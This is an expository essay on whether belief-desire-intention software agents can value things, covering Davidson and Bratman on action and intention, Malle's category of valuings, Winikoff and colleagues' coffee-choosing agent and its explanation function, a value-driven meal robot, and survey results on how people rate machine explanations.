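# Can a belief-desire-intention agent value anything?

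## Belief, desire, intention and valuing

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is one designed or described in terms of three kinds of mental state. Beliefs represent how things are, desires represent how things are to be, and intentions are commitments to a course of action. The model comes from the philosophy of human action, and since the 1980s computer scientists have used it to write programs that sequence aircraft, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and manage telecommunications networks.

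Suppose a belief-desire-intention program buys its user a coffee and, when the user asks about the choice, outputs "I prefer good coffee". Does it value good coffee? It had the goal of getting coffee, so it has a desire in the designers' sense. A person who gave the same answer would usually also mean that she cares how coffee tastes and would be sorry to get a bad cup. The designers may have put nothing like this into the program, or they may have included a ranking of coffees that has some of the same effects. To tell which, we need to know what beliefs, desires and intentions already explain, and what valuing would add.

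### Explaining an action by belief and desire

Many later accounts of action explanation start from Davidson's 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his view, anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, called a pro attitude, and believes that the action is of that kind. He calls the pair the primary reason. For example, a man walks into a café because he favours getting coffee and believes that walking in is a way to get it. Speakers rarely mention both the attitude and the belief, since a listener who hears "they sell coffee" can infer the desire.

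A primary reason explains an action only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. These are all descriptions of a single action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler. Similarly, a liking for good coffee might explain a purchase as buying good coffee, but not as spending four pounds.

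Philosophers say that the two halves of a primary reason, a belief and a desire, differ in direction of fit. A belief should fit the world, and it is false if it does not, whereas the world is meant to fit a desire, and the desire is unfulfilled if the world does not. A belief is like a café's stock list. If the list shows ten bags of beans and the shelf holds eight, the list is wrong and the manager corrects it. A desire is like the café's order to its supplier. If the order is for ten bags and the van brings eight, the order is not wrong, and the supplier has to bring two more.

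Davidson counts urges, passing fancies, moral views, aesthetic principles, economic prejudices, goals and values all as pro attitudes, so long as we can read them as attitudes towards actions of some kind. He also warns against confusing a pro attitude with a conviction that the action is worth doing. A man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never believe, even when he gives in, that drinking it would be worth doing. So a primary reason can explain an action completely without showing whether the agent valued what he did. The coffee program may therefore have a goal that explains its purchase, but that isn't enough to show that it values anything.

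A person can also have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason, which matters a great deal for machines that explain themselves. Suppose the man in the café wants good coffee and also wants to see a friend who works there. Both are reasons to go in, but he may have gone in only to see the friend. Davidson concludes that the reason on which someone acts is the cause of the action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* likewise bases his view on the fact that people have many reasons for what they do, and only a causal link picks out the one on which they acted.

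### Why intention is a separate state

In 1963 Davidson thought he did not need to treat intentions as separate states. He argued that saying James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother only describes James's going to church more fully, by giving his reason. He later gave this view up. In the introduction to his collected essays, he writes that intending to do something turned out to be the hardest notion in this area and came to seem the basic one.

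The American philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory around intention. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) starts from the observation that people are planners. They decide in advance what they will do, and sometimes they choose between options that are equally attractive given everything they want and believe. If two cafés are equally good and equally near, a person's desires don't favour either one, but she can still decide on one, tell a colleague to meet her there, and stop thinking about it. Bratman (1987) developed this into a book-length planning theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that people fill in as they go.

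Intentions have to be consistent in a way that desires do not, because plans have to coordinate what a person does over time. Bratman defines two grades of consistency. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they could all go into one overall plan that is internally consistent, and strongly consistent if that plan could also be consistent with what the person believes. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today while knowing that there is time for only one, but she makes a mistake if she intends to do both.

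Bratman uses a video game to show the force of this demand for consistency. A player uses each hand to guide a missile towards a different target. He knows the machines are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each shot is difficult, and trying for both raises his chance of hitting one. Suppose he hits the left-hand target through skill, in just the way he was trying to. He hit it intentionally, but he cannot have intended to hit it. If he had, then by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the other target, and the two intentions would have been inconsistent with what he knew. He therefore wanted to hit each target and aimed at each without intending to hit either. Bratman infers that acting intentionally requires intending something, though not always the very thing done.

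Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that an intention is a pair made up of a desire and a belief. The dispute is over whether such pairs can have three features that Bratman assigns to intentions: they control conduct, they have inertia (people do not keep reopening them), and they feed into further reasoning. If they can, intention is not a third kind of state. Programmers can give a program a separate store of commitments whether or not people have one.

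### From a theory of planning to a program

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched the reasoning component of an artificial agent with limited time and computing power. One of the main functions of a plan in this design is to reduce how much further reasoning the agent has to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, connected this idea with a formal logic and working software, including OASIS, an air-traffic system then under trial at Sydney airport.

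Rao and Georgeff argue for intentions on engineering grounds. An air-traffic program needs one component, its beliefs, to record the state of the wind, the runways and the aircraft. It needs another, its desires, to record its objectives, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01 and maximising the use of the runway, which may not all be possible together. With only beliefs and desires, the program could recompute the best course of action every time something changed, but the world might change again during the computation. Or it could carry out its first choice regardless of changes and risk failing. They propose storing the chosen course of action as an intention and reconsidering it only when something significant happens.

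The program then runs in a cycle:

1. It reads a queue of events and generates a list of options.
2. It deliberates, which means that a procedure selects some of the options.
3. It adds the selected options to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an action now, it executes the action.
5. It takes in new events from outside.
6. It drops desires and intentions that it has achieved, and those that have become impossible.

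An agent's stubbornness depends on when it drops an intention. The OASIS component that schedules landings keeps to its sequence until it believes all the aircraft have landed or no longer believes the next one can arrive on time. A change in the wind alone does not make it reschedule.

*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) uses an imaginary household robot called Bobby to show what happens when an agent gets this balance wrong. The first version of Bobby abandons each errand as soon as somebody gives it another. The second keeps its commitments but leaves each one to the last minute, so it reaches the grocery shop just after closing time. The third can schedule tasks but cannot rearrange them, so when it is told to clean the house, it drops the shopping for dinner. In each case the problem is how Bobby's commitments fit together over time, not what Bobby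 wants.

None of the six steps is called "valuing", so we have to look for where a standard of better and worse enters. Rao and Georgeff start from a decision tree in which each path has a probability and a payoff, a number for how good the outcome is. A rule such as maximising expected utility, which weights each payoff by its probability and adds up the results, picks the best path. They then divide the tree among the three attitudes, assigning probabilities to beliefs, payoffs to desires, and the best paths to intentions. At this stage, the desires contain something like a preference. Next, for cases where good estimates are lacking, they reduce the numbers to yes or no, so that the agent either desires something or does not. Such an agent can desire both good coffee and bad coffee, but its desires cannot record that it prefers the good one. That ranking has to be somewhere else, most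 likely in the deliberation procedure.

An agent can also appear to value something because of the plans it was given. In OASIS there may be many ways for an aircraft to reach the airport on time, including flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents only plans that are as fuel-efficient as possible. Every choice these agents make therefore respects fuel economy, though they need no state that represents fuel economy as good. The people who wrote the plans are better candidates for valuing fuel economy than the agents are, although an observer might well say that the agents value it.

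More recent descriptions of the model have not separated goals, preferences and values. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) define desires as covering all three. They add, as Bratman would, that intentions must be consistent but desires need not be. Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have incompatible desires when they introduce the term, but then adopt a logic in which desires must be consistent. They say they are arguing that the three attitudes are necessary, not that they are adequate, so their position allows for a fourth.

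### Valuing as a kind of reason

A candidate for the fourth comes from the study of folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by mental states. *F.EX* (Malle, 2000) is a manual for researchers who classify people's explanations of behaviour. In Malle's scheme, an explanation counts as a reason if it cites something that the agent had in mind when deciding and took as grounds for acting. Reasons are of three types. Desires can be fulfilled, as when someone went back into the house to get a wallet. Beliefs can be true or false, as when someone started a diet because he thought he had gained too much weight. Valuings are appreciations, likings, attitudes and the like, and Malle's examples include "I liked the music" and "I enjoy skiing". A liking for the music one has just heard cannot be fulfilled and is not true or false, so it is neither a desire nor a belief.

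Small differences in everyday wording can change how Malle classifies a reason, and they are easy to miss. If someone plans to invite a woman because he would like to get to know her better, "would like to" means "wants to", and Malle codes a desire. If Anne applauded the musicians because she liked how they played, he codes a valuing. Being interested in mathematics is a valuing, while being interested in going somewhere is a desire. Fearing that something will happen is usually a belief, but being afraid of the new people at a party is a negative valuing. "I applauded because the show was good" gives a belief, since the speaker offers a supposed fact about the show. The coffee program could therefore give three different kinds of reason by outputting "I want a good coffee", "this coffee is good" or "I like this coffee". The sentence it did output is hard to classify because "prefer" is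 not one of the verbs that Malle lists as typical marks of a valuing.

A person's stable values may help explain an action without being among her reasons for it. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, contrast two answers to the question of why Jessie punished her son. "Because she thought that he was the one who broke the window" gives her reason. "Because she is a tyrant" gives part of the background that led to her reasons, but is not itself a reason, since Jessie surely never thought "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish him." Malle's manual has separate codes for stable attitudes and values that form part of this background and for valuings that are reasons. For example, a lasting commitment to thrift may explain why a low price appealed to someone on a given day, even if she wasn't thinking about thrift when she chose.

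This scheme classifies what people say. Malle and Knobe (2001), writing about desire and intention, expressly set aside what such states ultimately are and ask how people use the concepts. Malle's definition of valuings is also largely negative. It specifies what a valuing is not and lists some verbs by which to recognise one, which is enough for coders to sort sentences but leaves the nature of the attitude open. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of that nature, including a later one by Bratman. Everyday thought about action also has little need for valuings. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, lists five things that people look for when they judge an action intentional: a desire for an outcome, a belief that the action will lead to it, an intention, the skill to carry it out, and awareness of doing so. Valuing is not on the list, so an agent could act intentionally by this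 standard without valuing anything.

### Value, valuing, preference and desire

The example of an office worker shows how a value, a valuing, a preference and a desire differ. Thrift is one of her values, a general standard that she applies to coats and train tickets as much as to drinks. She likes the free coffee in the office kitchen, which is a valuing, an attitude in favour of a particular thing. She would rather have the kitchen coffee than the café's, which is a preference because it ranks one option above another. At eleven o'clock she wants a cup, which is a desire.

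Each of these can change without the others changing. After her third cup she no longer wants coffee, though she likes it as much as before. If the café starts giving coffee away, she may come to prefer the café's without liking the kitchen's any less. She could also prefer the kitchen coffee to a vending machine's even if she likes neither, since preferring only requires comparing the two, while valuing requires an attitude for or against the thing itself. Her colleague may like the same coffee without being thrifty.

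### Three questions to put to an agent

An agent's valuing is distinct from its desires and preferences only if they don't fully account for what the agent is like or what it would do. The coffee program has a goal and may have a ranking of coffees. If everything it does follows from these, then "it values good coffee" is another way of describing them. That description may be harmless, but there is nothing further for it to explain.

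A belief-desire-intention agent's valuings are coherent if they are consistent with one another and with its beliefs and choices. Bratman's contrast between desires and intentions gives two models of how coherent they must be. Valuings might be like intentions, which should be consistent, or like desires, which can conflict without making the agent irrational, as when it likes both quiet evenings and loud parties. But an agent has to choose, and conflicting likings don't settle a choice until the agent ranks them. If it ranks tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above tea, then whichever drink it picks, it ranks another higher.

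Davidson's point about reasons and causes also bears on whether the agent's valuings ground its actions. A valuing grounds an action if the choice depended on it, so that the agent would have chosen differently with a different valuing. A programmer could write one piece of code that selects the nearest coffee and another that outputs "I prefer good coffee" whenever somebody asks. The output might describe the cup correctly, if the nearest coffee happened to be good, but changing it to "I prefer cheap coffee" would not change which cup the program buys.

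## An agent that chooses coffee and explains its choice

In *Why bad coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues (2021) aim to explain an agent's choices using the same things the agent uses to make them: its goals, its beliefs about which options are open, and its ranking of those options. They follow Malle in treating desires, beliefs and valuings as three kinds of reason, so they add valuings to the usual belief-desire-intention model. Winikoff and colleagues published a summary of the work in 2022.

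The example is about Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university. The kitchen near his colleague Ann's office has a free machine, but it needs a staff card and produces only a "coffee-like substance". Ann's office has a pod machine that makes nice coffee. A shop a few buildings away sells good coffee but charges for it. Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, and least about distance. The agent in the model has Jo's options and priorities.

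### The goal tree

Winikoff and colleagues represent the agent's plans as a goal tree, a diagram of how a goal breaks down into subgoals, alternative options and actions. At the top is the goal of getting coffee. Below it are three options, and the agent needs only one of them. Each option is a sequence of steps:

- For shop coffee, the agent goes to the shop, pays and gets the coffee.
- For office coffee, it goes to Ann's office, takes a pod and makes the coffee.
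- For kitchen coffee, it gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and uses the machine. Getting a card involves a further choice, since the agent may have its own card or may borrow a colleague's.

The actions at the bottom of the tree can have pre-conditions, which must hold before the agent acts, and post-conditions, which hold afterwards. For example, the kitchen machine works only if the agent has a card and is in the kitchen. Going to the kitchen has the post-condition that the agent is there.

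Each of the three main options also has a condition for choosing it and an annotation that describes what the agent would get:

| Option | Condition | Quality | Cost | Distance from Ann's office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | A staff card is available | Bad | None | Near |
| Ann's office | Ann is in | Good | None | None |
| Shop | The agent has money | Very good | High | Far |

The agent chooses based on what it believes about the conditions, so it can choose wrongly. If it believes Ann is in her office but she has just left for a meeting, it will walk there and fail to get coffee.

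The annotations describe the shop's coffee as very good, expensive and far away. A coffee lover and a miser could both accept this description, so the annotations alone do not favour any option. To rank the options, the agent also needs an ordering based on Jo's priorities.

### Answering "why did you do that?"

To explain an action, the program uses a function that takes the goal tree, a record of what the agent did, and a question of the form "why did you do A?". The function works down from the top of the tree:

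1. If the agent never did A, the function returns a symbol meaning that the question does not make sense.
2. If the function has reached A itself, it returns A's pre-conditions, because the agent could not have done A without them.
3. At any other point in the tree, it finds the branches that contain something the agent did before A, and repeats the procedure on each of them. It ignores the other branches, since they could not have influenced A.
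4. If the point is a choice between options, it also adds the condition of the chosen option, the failed conditions of any options that were unavailable, and a preference for the chosen option over each of the others that were available.

Because of step 3, an explanation can include earlier choices. If a user asks why the agent got coffee from the kitchen machine, the function also checks how the agent obtained a card, and may add that the agent had its own.

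The function then adds other kinds of reasons. It includes later actions that depended on the one being explained, so the agent can say it went to the kitchen because it had to be there to get the coffee. It also includes the goals the action served, such as the desire to get shop coffee, but leaves out the broader goal of getting coffee because the narrower one implies it. Finally, it adds any options the agent tried without success. After failing to get pod coffee at Ann's office, the agent can partly explain its visit to the shop by citing that failure.

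Now suppose the agent knows from the start that Ann is out, and it has money and access to a staff card. It goes to the shop, and the user asks why. Going to the shop was the first thing it did, so there are no earlier actions to examine. At the top of the tree, however, there was a choice, and the function goes through the options:

- The agent chose the shop, whose condition was having money. This gives "I had money".
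- Ann's office was unavailable. This gives "Ann was not in her office".
- The kitchen was available and the agent did not go there. This gives a preference for very good, expensive coffee far away over bad, free coffee nearby.

The function adds that the agent had to be at the shop to get coffee there, and that it desired to get shop coffee. *Why Bad Coffee?* (Winikoff, Dignum and Dignum, 2018), an earlier version of the work, gives the same five reasons.

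A separate procedure puts the reasons into English. If the designers specified that quality matters most, the procedure can replace the comparison of annotations with a statement that the shop has the best coffee and that quality is the most important attribute.

### Changing the ordering

The agent could compare options on the attribute it ranks highest and look at the next attribute only if there is a tie. If it ranks quality first and Ann is out, it chooses the shop, because the coffee there is very good and the kitchen's is bad. If it ranks cost above quality and nothing else changes, it goes to the kitchen, because the coffee there is free and the shop's is expensive. Asked why, it would answer that a staff card was available, that Ann was out, and that it preferred free coffee to expensive coffee.

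The tree, the agent's beliefs and the annotations are the same in both cases. Only the ordering differs, and the agent chooses differently, so the ordering grounds the action in the sense that the choice depends on it.

An ordering can also make no difference to the agent's choice. If Ann is out and no card is available, the agent goes to the shop whatever it ranks first. The function then returns no preference, because no other option was available. If Ann is in and the agent has no money, it chooses between her coffee and the kitchen's. Both are free and hers is better, so it picks hers whether it puts quality or cost first. The function still returns a preference for Ann's coffee, which is correct because an agent that favoured bad coffee over good would have gone to the kitchen.

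The agent's choice depends as much on how the designers grade the options as on how they order the attributes. When Winikoff and colleagues state Jo's priorities, they distinguish only between coffee and coffee-like substances, but their annotations use three grades (bad, good and very good). Suppose quality comes first, Ann is in and the agent has money. With three grades, the agent goes to the shop. With two, Ann's coffee ties with the shop's on quality, and the agent goes to Ann's office because her coffee is free.

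The ordering can also change with the situation. In the 2018 version, Winikoff and colleagues imagine someone who prefers good coffee but drinks the free, bad coffee at the end of the month, when his salary has run out. The program can express this kind of exception by explaining that it chose the poorer coffee, even though quality is its most important attribute, because the kitchen was cheaper and closer. But the designers then need a rule for when cost and distance take priority over quality.

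### A robot that chooses a meal

The coffee agent starts with an ordering of its options. *No Pizza for You* (2017), an earlier paper by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, shows how a program might instead compute its choices from more general values. They point out that programmers often decide which plan an agent will use by listing the plans in order in a file, or by fixing a criterion such as saving time. This works for an agent with one kind of task, but they want agents with many tasks to apply the same values to all of them. In their example, a man trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday. He could still walk to the shop to buy it instead of driving, so his concern for health can affect how he travels even when it does not decide what he eats.

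The paper's main example is a robot that provides a meal for an elderly user. It can make toast, heat a frozen meal, or get a pizza from either a local company or a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable. Four values guide the choice: the user's desires, health, wealth and sustainability. These draw on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged basic human values in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides. The four values belong to the user, while the robot's own main value is to support the user.

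For each value *v*, the robot stores a target T(*v*) and a current state S(*v*), which measures how well the value is satisfied at the moment. The state falls over time if nothing promotes the value. Each value also has a salience, sal(*v*, *g*), a weight for how much it matters to the current goal *g*. The current importance of the value is then:

CI(*v*) = sal(*v*, *g*) × (max{T(*v*) − S(*v*), 0})²

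A value that has reached its target has no importance for the time being. Because the shortfall is squared, one large shortfall counts for more than two that are half its size. Each plan lists the changes it would make to the four states, and a program called a constraint solver finds the combination of plans that leaves the smallest total importance.

Suppose each state is 50 below its target. The table shows the changes from Cranefield and colleagues' example and the totals the formula gives, first with all four values weighted equally and then with only wealth counted. The agent chooses the option with the lowest total.

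| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total, equal weights | Total, wealth only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 7,674 | 3,249 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 9,126 | 2,601 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 10,331 | 4,900 |
| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 10,550 | 3,600 |

The frozen meal is the best choice when the values are equally important, and toast is the best when wealth overrides the rest. Cranefield and colleagues report the same two results. The figures for the local pizza are averages because the robot may walk to the shop in good weather, and walking is better for health and sustainability than driving. The effect on health therefore depends on the journey as well as the food, as it did for the man with the cake.

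They also report a case in which the local pizza wins, but their printed formula does not reproduce that result. In this case the state for desire is already 10 above its target, so the formula does not count satisfying the user's desire further in the pizza's favor. It gives the local pizza a total of 9,521 and the frozen meal 6,554. The example is better evidence that such a program can turn values into choices than that a user would want those choices.

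Cranefield and colleagues assume that the targets stay constant throughout the agent's life, while the states rise and fall. If a user has gone without coffee for a long time, the state for enjoyment is low and the robot has more reason to get some. After several cups the state is high and enjoyment no longer affects the choice, though its target has not changed. The target is therefore more like a lasting value and the shortfall is more like a desire, a distinction that the coffee agent's ordering does not make.

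### Values, valuings and preferences

The 2021 article discusses the differences between values, valuings and preferences. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, a later paper about agents that can follow or break rules, define the terms as follows:

- **Values** are general drivers of behaviour, such as social good or openness to change.
- **Valuings** are specific properties of an option, such as being fast or having a certain cost.
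- **Preferences** rank two or more options on the basis of their valuings and the agent's values.

The example is an agent that must get to work. Driving is fast and has a medium cost, while ridesharing is fast and expensive. Public transport is slower but sustainable, and walking is slow, sustainable and free. If the agent does not value sustainability, it prefers driving, then ridesharing, then public transport, then walking. If it does value sustainability, it counts each sustainable option as one step faster. Public transport then ties with driving on speed and comes first because it is cheaper. The agent describes the four options the same way in both cases, but its preference changes because its values do.

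In this program, valuings are beliefs. The code stores the belief that walking is slow in the same way as any other belief, and it would be false if walking were fast. But the paper also quotes Malle's definition, on which valuings "directly indicate the positive or negative affect toward the action or its outcome". Affect means feeling, and the slowness of a walk does not indicate any feeling about it, since some people enjoy a slow walk to work and others resent it.

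Winikoff and his colleagues have used the word "valuing" differently elsewhere. In the 2018 paper, an agent's valuings are the options it appreciates more or less in a given situation, which is closer to an attitude. The coffee agent expresses a valuing by saying it "preferred" one thing to others, which is a comparison. So we can't tell from the label "valuing" whether a program values anything. The coffee agent's annotations only describe the options, and its ordering of them is the better candidate for an attitude towards them.

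### When the stated preference did not select the action

Winikoff and colleagues' explanation function infers a preference from the fact that the agent went to the shop when it could have gone to the kitchen. It does not check what made the agent go to the shop. The inference is sound if the agent always chooses by its ordering. But if the agent used the first available plan in the file, and a programmer had listed the plan for shop coffee first, the function would falsely report a preference for the shop's coffee.

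*Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* closes most of this gap by making the preference part of the selection. Winikoff and colleagues add a test to each plan, so that the agent can use the plan only if it does not prefer another available plan for the same goal. But the agent's preference rules need not rank every pair of options, so two plans can both pass the test. The platform's ordinary selection method then picks one of them, and it would be wrong to explain the choice by saying that the agent preferred it to the other.

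More recent work addresses a narrower question, "why X rather than Y?". *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, describes a method that Winikoff published in 2026. The method collects the beliefs, desires and valuings that explain an action, then removes those that would apply equally to the alternative. If a user asked the coffee agent why it went to the shop rather than the kitchen, the method would drop Ann's absence, which is common to both options, and keep the preference for the shop's coffee.

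Davies and Esfandiari's own method starts from the program's log. It finds a plan that would have led to the alternative and compares that plan's conditions with those of the plan the agent used. It then searches the log for the last event that made a missing condition false. In one example, a household robot orders beer online instead of fetching some from the fridge. The log shows that the robot had just dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

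This method could explain why the coffee agent went to the shop rather than Ann's office, by finding the point at which the agent learned that Ann was out. It could not explain why the agent chose the shop over the kitchen, because nothing prevented the agent from going to the kitchen. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limitation and say that when several plans are available, the program has to record why it selected one of them, whether because of a priority, the order of the plans or a tie-breaking rule. These are also the cases in which a valuing could explain the choice. With such a record, the program could report whether it chose the shop because it preferred the coffee there or because the shop came first in the file.

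### Is the ordering a valuing?

One reason to doubt that the coffee agent values good coffee is that somebody else supplied its ordering. The model gives the agent no way to revise the ordering in light of experience or to defend it. If a user asked why the agent ranks quality above cost, the explanation function would have nothing to return, because it can explain only actions.

*Preference-based reasoning in BDI Agent Systems* (Visser, Thangarajah and colleagues, 2016) describes agents that also take their preferences from their users. A user can specify a preferred airline, for example, and the program then tries to book a flight with it. The user likes the airline and the program has a record of this that guides its choices, so it would be odd to conclude that the program likes the airline. Cranefield and colleagues likewise describe the values that guide the meal robot as the user's.

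But an attitude can belong to an agent even if it came from someone else, just as people's tastes are their own even when they come from parents and friends. Unlike the aircraft agents in OASIS, which had only fuel-efficient plans, the coffee agent has a plan for cheap coffee and a plan for expensive coffee, and its preference ordering determines which one it uses. In the norm-aware design, two agents with the same plans and the same information about the options could still choose differently, because each has its own preference rules. This is a reason to attribute the ordering to the agent, though it doesn't make the ordering a form of valuing.

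The lack of affect is harder to answer. Malle's definition mentions positive or negative feeling, and the coffee agent has none. The case of the unwilling addict will raise the question of whether valuing needs emotion, but the coffee agent has a problem even if valuing needs no emotion. Its ordering only compares options, and an agent can prefer one coffee to another, as the office worker could, without being for or against either. The word "bad" in the kitchen's annotation doesn't show that the agent is against bad coffee, because the program would run the same way if the designers replaced the three grades with the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

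The meal robot comes a little closer because its numbers have a zero point. Toast scores -10 for health, so it counts against health rather than just doing less for it than a frozen meal. A plan can therefore be good or bad for a value, as well as better or worse than another plan. This gives the robot the "for or against" that a bare ordering lacks, though it is still not a feeling.

One might also suspect that the coffee agent's valuings are just preferences. *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values* presents an architecture for agents with beliefs, values and goals, and claims that values cannot be reduced to the other two. The coffee agent supports this claim, because its choice changes depending on whether it puts quality or cost first, even though its goal and beliefs stay the same. But the values in that architecture are there to capture the agent's preferences, and once we know how the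 coffee agent ranks the options in each situation, valuings explain nothing more about its choices.

A value such as the office worker's thrift is more general than the coffee agent's concern with cost, which covers only three sources of one drink. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) criticises earlier research for treating a value such as privacy as a set of predefined preferences, on the grounds that values change and can support or oppose one another. The meal robot again does better than the coffee agent, because its concern for health is more general and affects both the food it picks and how it travels, but its designers still fix the targets and weights in advance.

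Defenders of the coffee agent can draw on Davidson to reply that an explanation need only cite the state that caused the choice. If the agent went to the shop because it ranks quality first, then "I preferred the better coffee" gives the right cause, and feelings about coffee would add nothing to the explanation. Winikoff and Sidorenko also found, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, that people were particularly likely to prefer explanations that included valuings, though people can prefer a false explanation.

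The reply is right about explanation, provided that the ordering selected the action. We can't tell whether it did from the agent's choices alone, because a lookup table with an entry for each situation could produce the same choices. The reply also doesn't show that the agent values good coffee. If the agent's designers changed "valuing" to "ranking" throughout the program, it would go to the same places for coffee, and its explanations would be just as accurate.

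## People judging a machine's explanations

People may find the coffee agent's explanations better when they mention its ordering, whether or not that ordering is a valuing. Winikoff and colleagues report two surveys in which people compared explanations with and without valuings. One was about the coffee agent, and the other was about SAM, an imaginary phone assistant that buys a bus ticket without being asked.

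### The coffee survey

Winikoff and colleagues recruited 109 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned the participants at random to three groups, and each group read about a different choice by the agent. Everyone then ranked five explanations of that choice. The examples here fit an agent that got its coffee from Ann's office:

| Type of explanation | Example |
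|---|---|
| Valuing and beliefs | "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money" |
| General valuing | "This is the best possible coffee available" |
| Specific valuing | "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop" |
| Beliefs | "I've no money; Ann was in her room" |
| Desire and beliefs | "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room" |

People preferred two kinds of explanation, the specific valuing and the combination of a valuing with beliefs, to the other three. Two of the groups also preferred the combination to the specific valuing alone.

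The general valuing usually came last, behind even the explanations without a valuing. It did better only in the group whose agent had gone to the shop, where the coffee was the best of the three. So adding a valuing does not always improve an explanation. The specific valuing compares the chosen coffee with the alternatives, while the general one does little to explain why the agent didn't choose them.

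### The SAM survey

Winikoff and Sidorenko asked people to imagine that SAM knows they usually get home by walking, cycling or catching a bus. As they are about to leave, the phone alerts them that SAM has bought a bus ticket. They are surprised, because they typically walk or cycle, so they press a button marked "please explain". SAM's full explanation has four kinds of element:

- **Beliefs:** there was no bicycle available, and there was money for the bus.
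- **A valuing:** the bus is quicker than walking, "and I believe that is the most important factor for you".
- **A link** between two actions: SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could go by bus.
- **A desire:** SAM wanted to allow the user to catch the bus.

Each participant saw five explanations in random order, made from different combinations of these elements. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on whether it was believable, acceptable and comprehensible, and then ranked all five:

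| Elements in the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuing | First |
| All four elements | Joint second |
| Valuing only | Joint second |
| Beliefs and desire | Joint last |
| Beliefs only | Joint last |

Winikoff and Sidorenko then estimated the effect of each element with a statistical model of the rankings. Including a valuing raised the odds that people would prefer an explanation by 1002.3%, which would turn even odds between two explanations into about 11 to 1. A belief raised the odds by 127% and a desire by 71.6%, though the difference between beliefs and desires was not statistically significant. A link lowered the odds by 68.65%.

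Winikoff and Sidorenko report only 74 responses, and their sample was far from representative. They recruited participants through undergraduate lectures at the Otago Business School in New Zealand, emails to students at two colleagues' institutions, and social media.

The five fixed explanations also limit what the percentages mean. Only the longest explanation included a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link, as Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge. They therefore do not recommend leaving links out. Only one pair of explanations differs by the valuing alone, with one giving beliefs and a valuing and the other just the beliefs. The ranking of the explanations is a safer result than the 1002.3%, which depends heavily on how people reacted to one sentence about one bus journey.

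### Why the valuing helped

In this scenario, only the valuing explains why SAM chose the bus over walking. SAM's beliefs explain why the user could not cycle and why she could take the bus, but she could still have walked. People may have ranked the valuing highly because it completed the explanation. They might have ranked a belief just as highly if it had ruled out walking, such as a belief that the footpath was flooded.

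Research on how people judge explanations of each other's behaviour supports this reading. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni propose that people judge an explanation by its simplicity and its rational support, meaning how sensible it makes the behaviour. In their experiments, people seemed to use both standards when the explanations differed in what someone liked or disliked, but only rational support when the explanations differed in what someone knew. The lack of a bicycle gives SAM's purchase little rational support while the user can still walk.

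The surveys probably also did not test valuings in Malle's sense. He codes supposed facts as beliefs, so "This coffee is better than the kitchen" counts as a belief, and so does SAM's sentence, which contains the words "I believe". Neither uses a phrase such as "I like" or "I enjoy". The surveys are therefore good evidence that people want to know how the options compare and which comparison mattered, but weaker evidence that they want a machine to express likes and dislikes.

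### Whose valuing does SAM report?

Read literally, SAM's sentence is about what the user values. It is true if she cares most about getting home quickly, but her habit of walking or cycling is some evidence that she cares more about exercise or fresh air. If she told SAM so, SAM would have a mistake to correct, just as the café manager does when the stock list is wrong. But if SAM simply liked fast journeys, her preference for walking would not make that a mistake.

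People are often in SAM's position. A secretary who hates flying may book her manager a flight because she believes that arriving early matters most to him. If he asks why, she can truthfully answer that flying is the fastest option and that he cares about speed. He can't tell from her answer whether she values speed herself. She might value doing her job well or only want to be paid.

Suppose a real version of SAM learned that its user cares most about exercise. If it then stopped buying bus tickets when she could walk, it had been buying them because of its belief about her. If it kept buying them, something else, perhaps a fixed preference for speed, was making it choose the bus, and its explanation was false.

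Even if the belief grounded the purchase, it could not have done so alone, because SAM must also be built to act on what its user cares about. Cranefield and colleagues treated the corresponding feature of their meal robot as the value of supporting the user. In SAM it might be a value, a goal or just a line of code that looks up the user's priorities. The only desire in the explanation is to let the user catch the bus. That desire is too narrow, because it would not lead SAM to advise a user who wanted exercise to walk.

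In the coffee survey, the agent itself wanted the coffee, whereas SAM was acting for somebody else. People favoured valuings in both surveys, which suggests that they may not care whose valuing an explanation cites. But the scenarios differ in many other ways, so a better test would keep the bus journey and change only the words "for you". SAM's belief about what the user values is a second-order mental state, meaning one about someone else's mental state. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, observe that researchers have paid little attention to how people attribute such states to robots.

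### Liking an explanation and trusting the system

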